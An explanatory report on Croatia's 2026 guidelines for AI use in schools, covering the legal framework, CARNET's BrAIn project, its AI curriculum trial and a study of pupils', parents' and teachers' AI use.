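# Croatia's 2026 guidelines for the use of AI in schools

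## Background: Croatian schools, CARNET and who decides about AI in class

On 22 April 2026 the Croatian Academic and Research Network, CARNET, announced guidelines for the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Croatia's primary and secondary schools. CARNET is a public institution under the education ministry that supplies schools with internet access, digital services and training. It produced the guidelines as part of BrAIn, its project on AI in education. Its announcement, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Education Published* (2026), names the Catholic University of Croatia and the Commission for the Ethical Application of Digital Technologies as collaborators. The guidelines are mainly for teachers. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, gives February 2026 as the publication date, so the text may have circulated for some weeks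 before the announcement.

The effect these guidelines can have depends on who makes the final decisions about Croatian classrooms, and several bodies share that power.

### Schools and subjects

Croatian children attend primary school for eight compulsory years, from age six or seven to fourteen or fifteen. Many countries split these years into primary and lower secondary school. Advice for Croatian "primary schools" therefore has to suit both children who are learning to read and teenagers who write essays.

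Secondary school is voluntary, but about 99.5 per cent of pupils go on to it, according to the *Overview* (2025) by Eurydice, the EU's information network on education. Grammar schools and art schools last four years. Grammar schools end in the state matura, an exam that also gives access to university. Vocational programmes take one to five years, depending on the occupation, and their pupils sit the matura only if they want to go on to higher education. In 2020/2021, grammar schools had 30.6 per cent of secondary pupils and art schools 3.2 per cent, so about two thirds were in technical, industrial and craft schools.

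Whether a pupil studies a given subject depends on its legal status under the Education Act (*Zakon o odgoju i obrazovanju u osnovnoj i srednjoj školi*, Narodne novine, 2008, as amended up to 2023). Alongside compulsory subjects, there are electives (*izborni*). A pupil chooses an elective by 30 June for the following school year, with a parent's written consent, and must then attend all year. Secondary schools also offer optional subjects (*fakultativni*) as far as their means allow, using curricula they adopt themselves. A pupil who signs up for one must also attend all year. Extracurricular activities are outside a pupil's compulsory load, but a school may credit them towards the pupil's obligations.

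English descriptions of BrAIn blur these categories. The project offers secondary schools a course called "Artificial Intelligence: From Concept to Application", which Cedefop's *Digitalisation of education* calls an elective, but the Croatian curriculum Cedefop links to is for a *fakultativni* (optional) subject. In primary schools the course is an extracurricular activity. It is therefore voluntary for both schools and pupils.

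### Who decides what

The minister of science, education and youth adopts the national and subject curricula and sets the number of hours for each subject. The ministry also approves training programmes for teachers. The Education and Teacher Training Agency is an advisory body for general education. According to PREMC's short profile, *Education and Teacher Training Agency (ETTA)*, the agency trains working teachers, examines newcomers for their first licence, handles promotion to the ranks of mentor and adviser, and supervises professional work. A separate agency handles vocational education.

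A board of seven holds formal power in each school. The school's founder, usually a town or county, appoints three members, the teachers' council two, the parents' council one and the staff one. The board adopts the school's statute and, by 7 October each year, the school curriculum, which sets out the optional subjects, extracurricular activities and projects on offer. To run the AI course, a school has to include it in that curriculum and get written consent from the parents of students who join.

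Principals propose the school's statute to the board and, together with the teachers' council, propose the school curriculum. Principals also visit lessons and are responsible for the legality of everything the school does. The board appoints them for five years, with the minister's consent.

The Education Act lists freedom of pedagogical and methodical work among its principles, so teachers can choose their methods within the national curriculum and the state's standards. A history teacher can, for example, have a class question a chatbot about the causes of the First World War and then check the answers against the textbook, as long as no other rule prevents it. Teachers have less freedom in grading, because the ministry regulates it separately in *Pravilnik o načinima, postupcima i elementima vrednovanja učenika* (2010), which covers the methods of assessment and teachers' rights and duties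 in carrying it out.

The state budget pays school salaries, the founder's budget covers running costs, and either may contribute to computers and software. A teacher who is free to use an AI tool may still depend on the town or county for a paid licence.

### What a law, an ordinance and a guideline can oblige a school to do

Parliament passes laws, which can include penalties for breaking them. Under the Education Act, a school that breaks the rules on curricula or uses unapproved textbooks risks a fine of 660 to 1,320 euros. The responsible person at the school risks a separate fine of 260 to 660 euros.

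An ordinance (*pravilnik*) is a set of detailed rules that a minister issues on the authority of a law. Schools must follow ordinances too, including the recent rules on phones. On 5 March 2026 the official gazette published the ministry's *Pravilnik o izmjenama i dopunama Pravilnika o kriterijima za izricanje pedagoških mjera* (2026), which amends the ordinance on disciplining pupils. Using a phone or similar device anywhere in a primary school now counts as misbehaviour, unless the school approves it for educational, health or other purposes. Unpermitted use during lessons is a more serious category of misbehaviour, and that rule is not limited to primary schools. Schools had 90 days from the day the rules took effect to bring their statutes into line.

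The amendment does not mention AI, but under it a primary pupil may open a chatbot on a phone at school only for a purpose the school has approved.

Several offices enforce the rules. The county administration, or the city office in Zagreb, checks school statutes. If it finds a provision contrary to the law or to an ordinance, it gives the school 30 days to correct it. If the school does not, the office suspends the provision and asks the ministry to annul it. Education inspectors, who work within the ministry, can open a case on their own initiative, according to gov.hr's *Education Inspectorate*. A school that fails to discipline pupils in accordance with the minister's ordinance commits an offence under the Education Act, punishable by a fine.

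*Ministarstvo uvodi nova pravila za korištenje mobitela u školama* (023.hr, October 2025) reports that the ministry chose this route for phones because the Act does not list other kinds of pupil misbehaviour either, and because a ban without a sanction is not really a ban.

A guideline cannot be enforced in this way. Ignoring one is not an offence under the Education Act, which penalises only breaches of the Act itself, of official decisions and of particular ordinances. So by the ministry's own reasoning about phones, a guideline is poorly suited to forbidding anything. It is better suited to showing willing teachers how to do something well. Its content can still become binding indirectly if a school board writes parts of it into the school's own rules, or if a passage repeats a duty the law already imposes.

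Two European Union laws affect how schools can use AI, and both apply in Croatia without further legislation by its parliament. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for the makers and users of AI systems according to how risky a use is. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the handling of personal data, which in a school includes pupils' names, grades and written work.

### CARNET and the e-Schools programme

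CARNET answers to the ministry, which answers to the government, according to *Application of artificial intelligence-based digital technologies in education*, CARNET's description of BrAIn. CARNET can advise schools, equip them and train their staff, but the minister has the power to adopt curricula and issue ordinances.

CARNET mostly provides schools with infrastructure. It runs the network that their teachers and pupils use, and data centres that host educational applications. It also houses the National CERT, which handles computer security incidents. It trains teachers online and at regional centres in Zagreb, Osijek, Rijeka, Split and Varaždin. In its advice to teachers, CARNET (2026) recommends official channels for messages to parents and gives its own platform, Informativka, as an example.

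These services also give CARNET systems that can supply data on pupils' behaviour and results. Within BrAIn, it plans to use such data for an AI system that recommends what a pupil should work on next. CARNET is therefore building an AI product for schools while also advising them on the careful use of AI. This gives it practical knowledge that a ministry department might lack, but also an interest in schools using AI.

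Schools mostly know CARNET from e-Schools, the programme that equipped them. Its pilot ran from March 2015 to August 2018 in 151 schools, just over a tenth of the total. CARNET improved their networks and equipment, trained principals and teachers, and produced digital teaching materials. The evaluators rated each school's "digital maturity" on a five-level scale. At the start, 82 per cent of the schools were at level 2, "digital beginners", and by the end 98 per cent had reached level 3 or higher.

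That is a large shift, and Cedefop reports that the evaluation confirmed the case for extending the programme to all schools. But the scale rates schools, which can improve their scores through better equipment and planning, so the rise is not evidence that pupils learned more mathematics. Studying the effect on learning was a separate task for the National Centre for External Evaluation of Education in the next phase.

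The full programme began in September 2018 and covered 1,317 primary and secondary schools, almost every one in the country. It cost more than 170 million euros, which came from EU funds and the state budget. By the end of 2020, it had provided laptops to most teachers in the participating schools. In 2021, the organisers held 431 face-to-face workshops with 8,605 attendees. The programme ended in 2023, the year BrAIn began.

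### Generative AI, and how it got to pupils first

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content on request. The best-known kind is the chatbot, which runs on a language model. Developers build such a model by having a program repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers each time to improve its predictions. They then train it further to give useful replies. When a pupil types a question, the model builds its answer by repeatedly adding a fragment that is likely to follow the text so far.

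A chatbot's answer reads fluently whether or not it is right, so good style is no longer a sign that the writer understood the material. The text is also usually new, so a teacher who suspects a pupil of using a chatbot generally can't look for the original, as they could if the pupil had copied from Wikipedia.

The guidelines cover much more than chatbots. Some AI systems in schools sort and predict rather than generate text, for example by warning a teacher that a pupil is falling behind. Cedefop's summary of the guidelines lists such early-warning systems among the possible benefits of AI, along with assistive tools such as speech-to-text.

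New material normally enters Croatian classrooms slowly. A textbook needs approval before a school may use it, and a new compulsory subject needs a decision by the minister. e-Schools took eight years, including its pilot. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, did not have to go through any such process. It was a free website, so a pupil with a phone could use it for homework the same evening without the school buying, installing or approving anything.

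Cedefop reports that by 2025, about 40 to 50 per cent of secondary pupils in BrAIn's survey said they used AI daily for learning and homework. Their teachers used it less and were asking for clearer guidance.

### Teaching about AI and teaching with AI

A school can respond to this by teaching about AI or teaching with it, two approaches that are easy to confuse. Teaching about AI covers topics such as how a model learns from data, why it makes mistakes and who holds the copyright in what it produces. Teaching with AI means using it as a tool to teach something else, as when a chemistry teacher asks a chatbot to draft practice questions at three levels of difficulty. CARNET's training for BrAIn included both, with one webinar on the origins and development of AI and another on learning and teaching with it.

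The Slovak curriculum document *AI v škole* (2025) argues that showing pupils a series of apps is no replacement for lessons about AI, just as a visit to the zoo is no replacement for systematic lessons in zoology. But lessons about AI do not ensure that pupils use it sensibly, since a pupil may understand quite well how a language model works and still let it write every essay.

In Croatia, the difference between teaching about AI and teaching with it also has a legal side. A course about AI takes hours in the timetable, so somebody has to adopt a curriculum and a school has to find a teacher and a slot. Teachers of any subject can start teaching with AI immediately, without extra hours, under the freedom of method in the Education Act. BrAIn's course teaches about AI and reaches the pupils who sign up for it. The guidelines deal largely with teaching with AI, which can reach every pupil,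 although CARNET also describes them as the basis for putting the course into practice.

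## 2022 to mid-2025: earlier advice, the BrAIn project and the trial of an AI curriculum

Before 2026, Croatian teachers had two substantial Croatian-language texts with advice on AI: a set of European guidelines from 2022 and a handbook from 2024. Neither came from the education ministry or was binding on schools.

### The European guidelines and the Croatian handbook

The European Commission's *Etičke smjernice namijenjene nastavnom osoblju za upotrebu umjetne inteligencije i podataka* (2022) is the Croatian edition of its ethical guidelines on AI and data for teachers and principals. The Commission released the guidelines in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. They are based on four values: human agency (people make their own decisions and answer for them), fairness, humanity (respect for people's dignity and well-being) and "justified choice" (a school can give factual reasons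 for its decisions and involves the people they affect).

The Commission took seven requirements for trustworthy AI from an earlier expert group: human oversight, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, privacy, technical safety and accountability. For each one, it wrote questions for schools to work through before or while using an AI system. One question under human oversight is whether pupils can opt out if nobody has dealt properly with a concern.

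In one of the cases the Commission also worked through, a supplier recommends a system that grades pupils' essays, marks their errors and checks for plagiarism. The school should find out whether anything prevents the system from treating some pupils unfairly, who will monitor its results, and whether the teachers and the principal understand how it arrives at a grade. A school that cannot answer the last question has a good reason to wait, but the Commission did not tell it to refuse. The Commission also warned that the questions cannot replace a full legal or ethical assessment, and that there was still little research on how AI affects education.

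All this assumes that the school chooses the system, and so can question the supplier, read the contract and set the terms of use. No school had chosen ChatGPT, so there was nobody to answer most of the questions about it.

*Umjetna inteligencija u obrazovanju* (Kralj, Blažić et al., 2024) is a handbook for teachers, support staff and principals. Ten authors wrote it through the association Suradnici u učenju ("Partners in Learning"). The first-named author, Lidija Kralj, had been one of the Commission's experts. The Agency for Electronic Media, Croatia's media regulator, and UNICEF published the handbook in April 2024, after ChatGPT's release, as part of a media literacy project. It carries a note that it does not necessarily express UNICEF's official views.

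Its advice deals much more directly with classroom use. A teacher who pastes a pupil's work into an AI system may break data protection law, and the system may later reproduce the material in answers to other people. Chatbots make more mistakes on subjects that their training data covers poorly, such as Croatian history, because most of that data is in English. A system that uses data on American pupils to predict exam results will probably predict badly for Croatian ones. Kralj and colleagues are also wary of software that adjusts the difficulty of tasks to each pupil, usually one of AI's main selling points in education, because a pupil whom the system rates as weak may never get to try a harder task.

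The handbook includes teacher-supervised activities for pupils over 13. In one, pupils read a conversation between a boy who is afraid of a maths test and Ema, a chatbot that reassures him. They then discuss what a friend could do for the boy that Ema cannot, and sort traits, such as making mistakes or giving a hug, by whether they belong to people, chatbots or both. A separate chapter covers teachers' own use of AI, including to produce materials and assess pupils' work.

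Kralj and colleagues listed the lack of clear guidelines for protecting children as one of the risks of AI, and a handbook from outside the ministry could not make up for that lack.

### A comparison made with chatbots

In Slovenia, which was preparing to write its own guidelines, Čotar Konrad and Lebeničnik (2025) compared the handbook with documents from Spain, Norway, the United States, two German states and what they took to be Canada, in *Analiza mednarodnih nacionalnih smernic za uporabo umetne inteligence v učenju in poučevanju*. They describe the handbook as a practical manual with ethics at its centre. In their summary, the benefits of AI are more efficient learning, material adapted to each pupil and help in preparing lessons, and the drawbacks are bias, loss of privacy, wrong information and too much reliance on the technology.

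They did much of the analysis with chatbots. They gave the documents to NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of texts, and to ChatGPT 4o, with one prompt about teaching and another about learning. They then compared the two sets of answers and drew up the tables themselves. ChatGPT also wrote the summaries.

The document labelled "Canadian" in the comparison comes from Cornell University, in New York State. For the Croatian handbook, the table has "no entry" under making education more accessible, although the handbook has a section on using AI to support adaptations, the usual term in Croatian schools for changes made for pupils with difficulties. Several of the benefits in the table, such as personal feedback in real time, closely match a passage in which Kralj and colleagues imagine a teacher's day full of AI. Straight after that passage, they ask readers whether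 they want this future, but the table leaves the question out. The comparison is a fair guide to the topics the handbook covers, but not to how strongly Kralj and colleagues recommend anything.

*Generative AI and the Croatian Educational System* (Mladenović, 2025) found no systematic use of generative AI in Croatian schools, but some teachers and office staff had started using ChatGPT on their own. The secretary of a Zagreb grammar school, for example, used it for paperwork. The government's education plan up to 2027 had already identified three problems: a lack of curricula for new technologies, uneven equipment and teachers' limited digital skills. It proposed teaching about AI in both compulsory and extracurricular activities, and the BrAIn project took up the extracurricular part.

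### What BrAIn consists of

BrAIn began on 1 September 2023 and runs until 1 September 2029. CARNET puts its total budget at 15,993,222 euros. The European Social Fund Plus, an EU fund for employment, education and skills, provides 85 per cent, or about 13.6 million euros, and the Croatian state budget provides the rest. The partners are the Croatian Catholic University, the agency for vocational and adult education and CroAI, an association that promotes AI.

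The work has four strands:

- Education and research covers the AI curriculum, digital teaching materials, teacher training and the research on pupils' well-being.
- "Smart recommendations" covers the planned recommendation system and the Virtual Learning Assistant, an AI tutor that works in Croatian.
- The network strand pays for software that finds faults in the schools' internet service and fixes them, ideally before anyone notices.
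- The cybersecurity strand automates the handling of security incidents and scans Croatian websites for weaknesses.

Half of BrAIn's strands concern infrastructure that pupils and teachers will hardly see. The curriculum and the guidelines are the project's best-known parts, but only some of the 16 million euros pays for them.

The project plan also includes an activity called the development of ethical and pedagogical norms, which is the part closest to the later guidelines. CARNET placed this activity under smart recommendations. It reasoned that automating parts of education can have long-term effects on society, especially when the systems learn from large amounts of pupil data, so privacy had to be part of the design from the start. These norms were for a product that CARNET was going to build. The 2026 guidelines had to cover much more, including what teachers face when pupils hand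 in essays that might have come from ChatGPT.

### The AI curriculum

The first versions of "Artificial Intelligence: From Concept to Application" date from 2024. The working group that wrote them included teachers of several subjects, school counsellors, computing specialists and people from business. Arjana Blažić, the handbook's second-named author, led the group, and Darko Rakić also worked on both texts. Much of Croatia's early advice on AI in schools therefore came from a small number of people.

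The version for primary schools, CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2024), describes an extracurricular activity for grades 7 and 8. The version for secondary schools, CARNET's *Kurikulum fakultativnog predmeta Umjetna inteligencija* (2024), describes an optional subject, which CARNET recommended for grades 2 and 3. Each version runs for two years at 35 hours a year, or about one lesson a week. Informatics teachers were the first choice to teach the curriculum, but any interested teacher could.

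The curriculum has two domains. Domain A covers what AI is and how to use it, and domain B covers safe and responsible use. An "outcome" is what a pupil should be able to do at the end. These are the outcomes for the first year in primary school:

| Outcome | What the pupil does |
|---|---|
| A.1.1 Recognises concepts of AI | Describes how AI developed and recognises its uses in daily life, school, industry and health care |
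| A.1.2 Recognises AI tools | Identifies tools, especially for learning, and thinks critically about using them |
| A.1.3 Uses AI to help with learning | Chooses ready-made prompts, adapts them and uses learning tools |
| A.1.4 Creates simple digital content with AI | Makes something that addresses a problem from their own surroundings |
| A.1.5 Explores trends in new technology | Looks into recent inventions and their effect on daily life |
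| B.1.1 Recognises AI's effect on everyday life | Tells reliable sources from less reliable ones and recognises deepfakes and fake news |
| B.1.2 Recognises safe and responsible behaviour online | Applies security rules, for example on passwords and phishing |
| B.1.3 Applies copyright when using AI | Uses what they know about copyright when working with AI-generated content |

The curriculum leaves teachers to design their own lessons, as outcome A.1.3 shows. First-year pupils choose ready-made prompts, the instructions typed into a chatbot, and adapt them to their needs. They do not yet write their own. For domain A as a whole, the content includes tools for translation, speech and quizzes, and the suggested activities include practical exercises, AI-assisted projects, and debates about the advantages and drawbacks of learning with AI. A teacher could, for instance, hand out a prompt that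 requests five quiz questions on the Roman Empire, have pupils change the topic and difficulty to suit their own revision, and then have them check the chatbot's answers against the textbook.

In the second year the outcome has the same wording, but pupils also write their own prompts and use AI to tailor their learning, follow their progress and test what they know. The course about AI therefore includes a good deal of learning with AI.

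One activity suggested in Domain B is a debate on copyright and on using AI for homework, essays and poems. Pupils can learn from that debate, but the question that most troubles teachers is whether to accept an essay written with a chatbot, and the curriculum has no rule on this.

In its answers to teachers, *Provedba kurikuluma “Umjetna inteligencija”*, CARNET explained that the grades were chosen because many digital tools have a minimum age of 12 or 13. For younger classes it suggested a shorter course, in which the teacher demonstrates the tools and concentrates on domain B. The handbook by Kralj and colleagues, from the same month as the curriculum, gave stricter age limits for AI systems, usually 18, or 16 in some countries, and 13 only in special cases with a parent's written consent. Pupils start grade 7 at 12 or 13, so under those limits many of them could not have used the tools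 themselves.

A version for grades 5 and 6, CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2025), followed in September 2025. Unlike the first primary version, it includes recommendations on age-appropriate tools and a chapter on assessing whether pupils have reached the learning outcomes.

### How the trial worked

The trial took place in the 2024/2025 school year. Any educator in a Croatian school could apply individually, with a web form and the principal's signed consent, and applications stayed open until the end of the project. CARNET set no minimum number of pupils and let each school choose the grade. The participants were volunteers, so the results come from teachers who already wanted to teach about AI and pupils who had signed up for extra lessons.

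A school that joined had to complete both years of a curriculum before the project ends. This was the school's obligation, not that of the teacher who had applied, but the school could reduce the hours, select only parts of the curriculum or build them into other subjects. CARNET's *Pitanja i odgovori korisnika vezano za javni poziv* (2025) confirms that the norm is 35 hours a year, 70 in all, but that schools can teach fewer if they cannot manage it.

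Participating teachers had little material help. BrAIn did not pay for the lessons or buy equipment for schools, and CARNET planned to produce the digital teaching materials only after the trial. Teachers could get licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, if their principal took up CARNET's offer. Participants could ask for a certificate, but CARNET awarded no points towards promotion.

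Counts of the participants vary. Croatia's own information note, the Council of the European Union's *Navigating the AI Era* (2026), reports 240 schools, nearly 5,200 pupils and more than 400 teachers in the pilot phase. CARNET has given a figure of 370 educators for the same number of schools, and Mladenović counted 293 teachers in 248 schools. Some of the difference may come from the date of each count, since teachers could join at any time. By any of these counts, a little under a fifth of Croatia's schools took part.

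Cedefop's *Pioneering AI curriculum piloted in Croatian schools* reports that 68 teachers and 1,018 pupils in 53 vocational schools took part in the trial, or about 15 pupils per teacher.

### What training teachers had

Everyone who taught the course had to attend at least one training session, which could be a webinar. Between August 2024 and February 2025 CARNET held four webinars, including one on everyday AI tools and one on the social and ethical side of AI. It also ran two workshops, one on classroom tools and teaching strategies and the other on making educational content with AI. It repeated both workshops at its regional centres. Teachers outside the trial could also attend.

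The trial required teachers to attend only one session, which kept it open to busy people, but they could choose the webinar on everyday tools and never attend the one on ethics. CARNET put the presentations, manuals and webinar recordings online so teachers could catch up later, though it is unclear how many did.

CroAI, like CARNET, trained school staff. Mladenović reports that its programme introduced more than 2,700 of them, in 13 counties, to the basics of AI. After the trial, CARNET began to use teachers who had taken part as trainers. In the webinars described in CARNET's *Teachers for Teachers* (2025), teachers who had taught the course showed colleagues what they had done with it.

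### What the teachers reported and what CARNET changed

Alongside the trial, CARNET ran action research, in which teachers try an approach in class, record what happens, adjust it and try again. Croatia's note to the Council of the European Union puts the number of teachers at 28. CARNET's *Presentation of research results on the experimental application of the curriculum* (2025) gives 27 teachers in 25 schools, with five mentored groups, and mentions both statistics and focus groups. By either count, these teachers were a small part of the trial. Action research is good for finding out which lessons work badly and why, but it cannot show how pupils who took the course fared compared with similar pupils who did not.

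The teachers were mostly positive. In a survey after the trial, which Cedefop summarises, three quarters of them described their pupils' interest in AI as high or exceptional, and over 90 per cent intended to continue in 2025/2026. The second figure is less impressive because the schools had already agreed to complete two years. But the agreement did not bind individual teachers, and schools had until 2029 to fulfil it, so most of the teachers probably did want to continue.

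The teachers' main difficulties were a lack of time, the need for more training and materials, and too few examples of good practice, according to Dobrić's *BrAIn*, a presentation from Cedefop's Croatian partner network. These difficulties fit the conditions of the trial, which had a single compulsory session and no ready-made digital content. Teachers had more success when they tied AI to something pupils knew. Some explained algorithms through the computer-controlled characters in video games, and others ran projects with the local community.

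In April 2025, only 135 pupils, from 16 vocational schools, also answered a survey. They liked the practical work, the relaxed atmosphere and the discussions of ethics, and most thought the course would be useful in their future jobs. Some could not see how it related to their own trade, and some worried that AI would take people's jobs. The first complaint is serious because the course has the same outcomes for future cooks and future electricians. These surveys recorded interest and opinions but did not test whether pupils had become any better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes, which is one of the course's aims.

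The second edition came out in April 2026. According to *Extended editions of the curriculum “Artificial Intelligence”* (CARNET, 2026), CARNET changed the content, goals, outcomes and suggested activities in response to the teachers' recommendations. It also moved the existing secondary course from grades 2 and 3 to grades 1 and 2 to make room for a new one in the last two grades. The new course, *Umjetna inteligencija* (CARNET, 2026), keeps the two domains but has pupils judge the quality of data and design their own digital solutions.

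Teachers in the trial had also wanted help choosing software, so CARNET wrote an overview of AI tools for learning and teaching. CARNET cautioned that the list is for information only and that listing a tool is not an official endorsement. The teacher still has to decide whether a tool suits a class.

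## January 2025 to March 2026: the study of 46 schools and the advice drawn from it

The surveys from the curriculum trial covered people who had volunteered to teach or take a course about AI. In the same school year, as part of BrAIn, CARNET and the Catholic University of Croatia ran a broader study of how pupils, parents and school staff use digital technology, including AI, and how this relates to young people's well-being. Marina Merkaš leads the university's research team. The university published the main results on 13 March 2026 in a press release, *Digital Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Increasingly Present in Education*. The partners call the study the first Croatian one on the subject to include pupils, parents and educational professionals at the same time.

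### How the study worked

The researchers began with 20 schools from all regions of the country. In January 2025 they met principals, teachers and support staff at these schools, explained the study's aims and agreed with each school how to collect the data. The Catholic University of Croatia's *Data collection has begun within the pilot research of the BrAIn project* (2025) then invited any other school that wanted to take part to write to the researchers by 17 February.

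By the end of May, 46 schools in 16 counties had taken part, 24 of them primary and 22 secondary. All of them belonged to BrAIn. The participants were:

| Group | Questionnaires | People in focus groups | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 3,913 | 299 | none |
| Parents or guardians | 924 | 51 | none |
| Teachers | 382 | 128 | none |
| Support staff | none | none | 23 |
| Principals | none | none | 22 |

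The study included 92 focus groups, or guided discussions, of about five people each. On average, 85 pupils, 20 parents and 8 teachers per school answered the questionnaires.

Merkaš (2026), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Education in Croatia*, calls this a convergent design. The researchers gathered statistics and held conversations over the same months, and used the conversations to interpret the statistics. For example, a questionnaire can show how many pupils use a chatbot nearly every day, and a discussion can show that they like it because it is fast. Merkaš counts more than 5,700 "voices", which is the sum of all the numbers in the table, so anyone who filled in a questionnaire and also joined a focus group is counted twice.

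### What pupils, parents and teachers reported

About 26 per cent of primary pupils and 40 to 50 per cent of secondary pupils said they used AI tools almost daily for learning. (Cedefop's summary shortens this to "daily".) The tools were mostly chatbots. Pupils used them mainly to look up information, have material explained and get help with assignments. Merkaš also lists presentations and writing.

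These uses leave very different amounts of work to the pupil. "Help with assignments" could mean asking a chatbot for a simpler explanation of photosynthesis or for a finished paragraph, so the percentages do not show how many pupils let AI do their work for them. Merkaš thinks the main risk is that pupils use AI without their teachers' knowledge and don't check its answers.

Pupils mostly used digital technology for entertainment, communication and social media. For school they used office and presentation software, apps that solve maths problems, and online quizzes, most often in informatics, maths, science and foreign languages. On average they approved of technology in their schools and thought they had enough support in using it. Merkaš is less satisfied and describes a gap between pupils' digital lives and purposeful learning with technology, which often depends on a school's resources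 and individual teachers' initiative.

Parents generally thought well of digital technology in education, especially for helping children work together on school tasks and for communicating with the school. Those who knew more about digital technology and AI, and who used devices with their children more often, were more positive. Parents in general were warier of AI. In the questionnaire, 87 per cent wanted insight into their children's interactions with AI tools, 84 per cent thought AI could reduce live communication and 70 per cent feared negative effects on development and well-being. Still, 41 per cent would support or encourage their child's use of AI.

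The last two figures add up to 111 per cent, so if the same parents answered both questions, at least 11 per cent were afraid of AI's effects but would still support its use. These views can be consistent, since a parent may expect a child to come across chatbots anyway and prefer that an adult is there to help. Parents in the study also saw promise in AI for personalised learning, but worried that children would rely on it too much and stop thinking critically.

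Teachers used technology to present material, for revision and for administrative tasks. They used AI less, mainly to prepare lessons. They saw potential in personalised learning and in assistive technology for pupils with difficulties, but wanted training, access to tools and clear guidelines. Merkaš also lists more basic obstacles: devices, stable internet, technical support, licences and a shortage of examples for particular subjects. The inclusion of devices and internet is a little surprising, because the e-Schools programme, which paid for networks and equipment, had ended less than two years before the study began.

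The study also found that 15 to 20 per cent of pupils reported daily exposure to risky content online, and 3 to 5 per cent reported behaving riskily online every day. These figures are a good reason to teach online safety, but they cover online life in general and do not measure harm from chatbots.

### How far the results reach

The 46 schools made up about 3.5 per cent of Croatia's primary and secondary schools and were not randomly selected. A school that joins an AI project, and perhaps also answers an open invitation to a study, probably has a principal or a few teachers interested in AI. This matters most for the teachers' answers, because teachers in other schools may well use AI less and have had less training. It matters less for the pupils' answers, because pupils had started using chatbots independently of their schools.

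A survey in neighbouring Slovenia makes the Croatian pupils' figures more believable. In spring 2025 the Slovenian Safer Internet Centre, at the University of Ljubljana, found that most pupils aged 12 to 15 and most secondary pupils already used generative AI, most often for schoolwork (Better Internet for Kids, *Almost all teenagers in Slovenia already use AI*). The two surveys support the same general picture but do not confirm each other's numbers, because having used a tool is a much lower bar than using it almost daily.

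The large number of pupils also gives less precision than it seems to. If the 3,913 pupils had been picked at random from the whole country, the margin of error on a percentage would be at most about 1.6 points. But pupils in one school share teachers, rules and friends, so their answers tend to be alike, and each extra pupil from the same school adds less information than a pupil from a new one. If only 5 per cent of the variation in answers came from differences between schools, the margin would grow to about 3.6 points. That is still small compared with the gap between 26 per cent and 40 per cent, so the finding that older pupils use AI more is fairly safe, at least for schools like these, since no margin of error can correct for the way the schools came into the study.

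The parents are a weaker sample. There were only 924 of them to 3,913 pupils, and people with strong feelings about a subject are usually the most willing to answer a questionnaire about it. The share of parents who wanted insight into their children's use of AI, 87 per cent, may therefore be higher than it would be among parents in general.

All these figures are also self-reported. Pupils who think using a chatbot is cheating may underreport their use, and others may forget some of it or not count the AI-written summaries at the top of search pages. Nobody checked the answers against records of use, and it is hard to tell whether the errors make the figures too high or too low.

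The study's subject was well-being, and its most important limit is that the harms it reports are opinions about what technology does. Pupils, parents and staff mentioned poorer concentration, superficial learning, plagiarism and effects on health. They may be right, and teachers in particular see a lot of pupils, but the fact that 70 per cent of parents fear harm doesn't show that technology causes it.

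The researchers also studied pupils' well-being. The Catholic University of Croatia's *Members of the BrAIn Project Research Group* says that Ana Žulec Ivanković presented results on the relationship between pupils' use of AI tools and several indicators of well-being at a psychologists' conference in Split in November 2025. The press release four months later gave no figure for that relationship. The pupils answered the questionnaire only once, so even a strong relationship would not show what caused it. If the pupils who used chatbots most were also the most stressed, the chatbots might be causing stress, stressed pupils might be turning to chatbots to get through their homework, or a year full of exams might be increasing both.

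Merkaš sums up the project's approach as "Not AI first. Evidence first." The study directly supports some of the advice that followed. Teachers said they lacked guidelines and training, so it is reasonable to advise schools to provide both. Merkaš also recommends using AI where it adds value, for instance through explanation, practice or feedback. The study did not compare pupils who learned in these ways with pupils who learned without AI, so this recommendation has to rest on other research or on professional judgement.

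### The main study, planned until 2028

The researchers treat the work of 2024/2025 as a pilot. The Catholic University of Croatia's *About the project* describes a main study planned for primary and secondary schools over the school years 2025/2026 to 2027/2028. It will again combine questionnaires with conversations and include pupils, parents and staff. The researchers want to use the results to develop a framework for digital literacy and well-being, and advice on the circumstances that make harm from technology more or less likely.

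BrAIn's plans include longitudinal monitoring, which means measuring the same things repeatedly over time. This would help most if the same pupils answered each year. A child in grade 7 in 2025/2026 would normally start secondary school in 2027/2028, so the researchers could follow how AI use changes with the move. They could see whether heavy chatbot use comes before or after a fall in well-being. They could also compare each pupil's answers with those from a year earlier, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as having parents who went to university.

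The published plan does not specify whether the same pupils will take part each year. If each round has new pupils, the study will show how habits in Croatian schools are changing, but not what happened to the individuals who used AI most.

Even repeated questions to the same pupils could not show for certain what caused a change in their answers, because much else will change over those three years. The ministry's rules on phones in primary schools date from March 2026, towards the end of the first planned year. If pupils in grades 5 to 8 report better concentration in 2027, the phone rules, the guidelines or simply being older could explain it. The phone rules apply to every Croatian primary school, so the researchers will have none without the rules for comparison. An experiment that gave a chatbot to some pupils but not to similar ones would better test AI's effects on learning.

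The last planned school year ends in summer 2028, about a year before BrAIn ends. That leaves some time to revise the project's advice based on the results, but CARNET and the university gave advice without waiting for them.

### The recommendations of February 2026

The university's researchers met CARNET's experts from 9 to 11 July 2025, within weeks of collecting the data. They reviewed the results from the 45 schools they had at that stage and drafted the first recommendations, according to the Catholic University of Croatia's *Research Workshop on Children and Youth Well-being* (2025). Study participants later commented on the recommendations. The finished text, *Preporuke za primjenu digitalnih tehnologija u obrazovanju za dobrobit djece i mladih* by Merkaš, Ciboci Perša and colleagues, is dated February 2026. Eight of its fourteen authors work at the university and six at CARNET.

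These recommendations are easy to confuse with the guidelines that CARNET announced in April, because the same two institutions worked on both within BrAIn and both draw on the pilot study. According to the Catholic University of Croatia's *Participation of HKS researchers at the CUC 2026 conference* (2026), the researchers presented the study at CARNET's conference in Rovinj, held from 15 to 17 April 2026, and the programme also included the guidelines. Cedefop dates the guidelines to February 2026, which is the date printed on the recommendations, so it may have confused the two.

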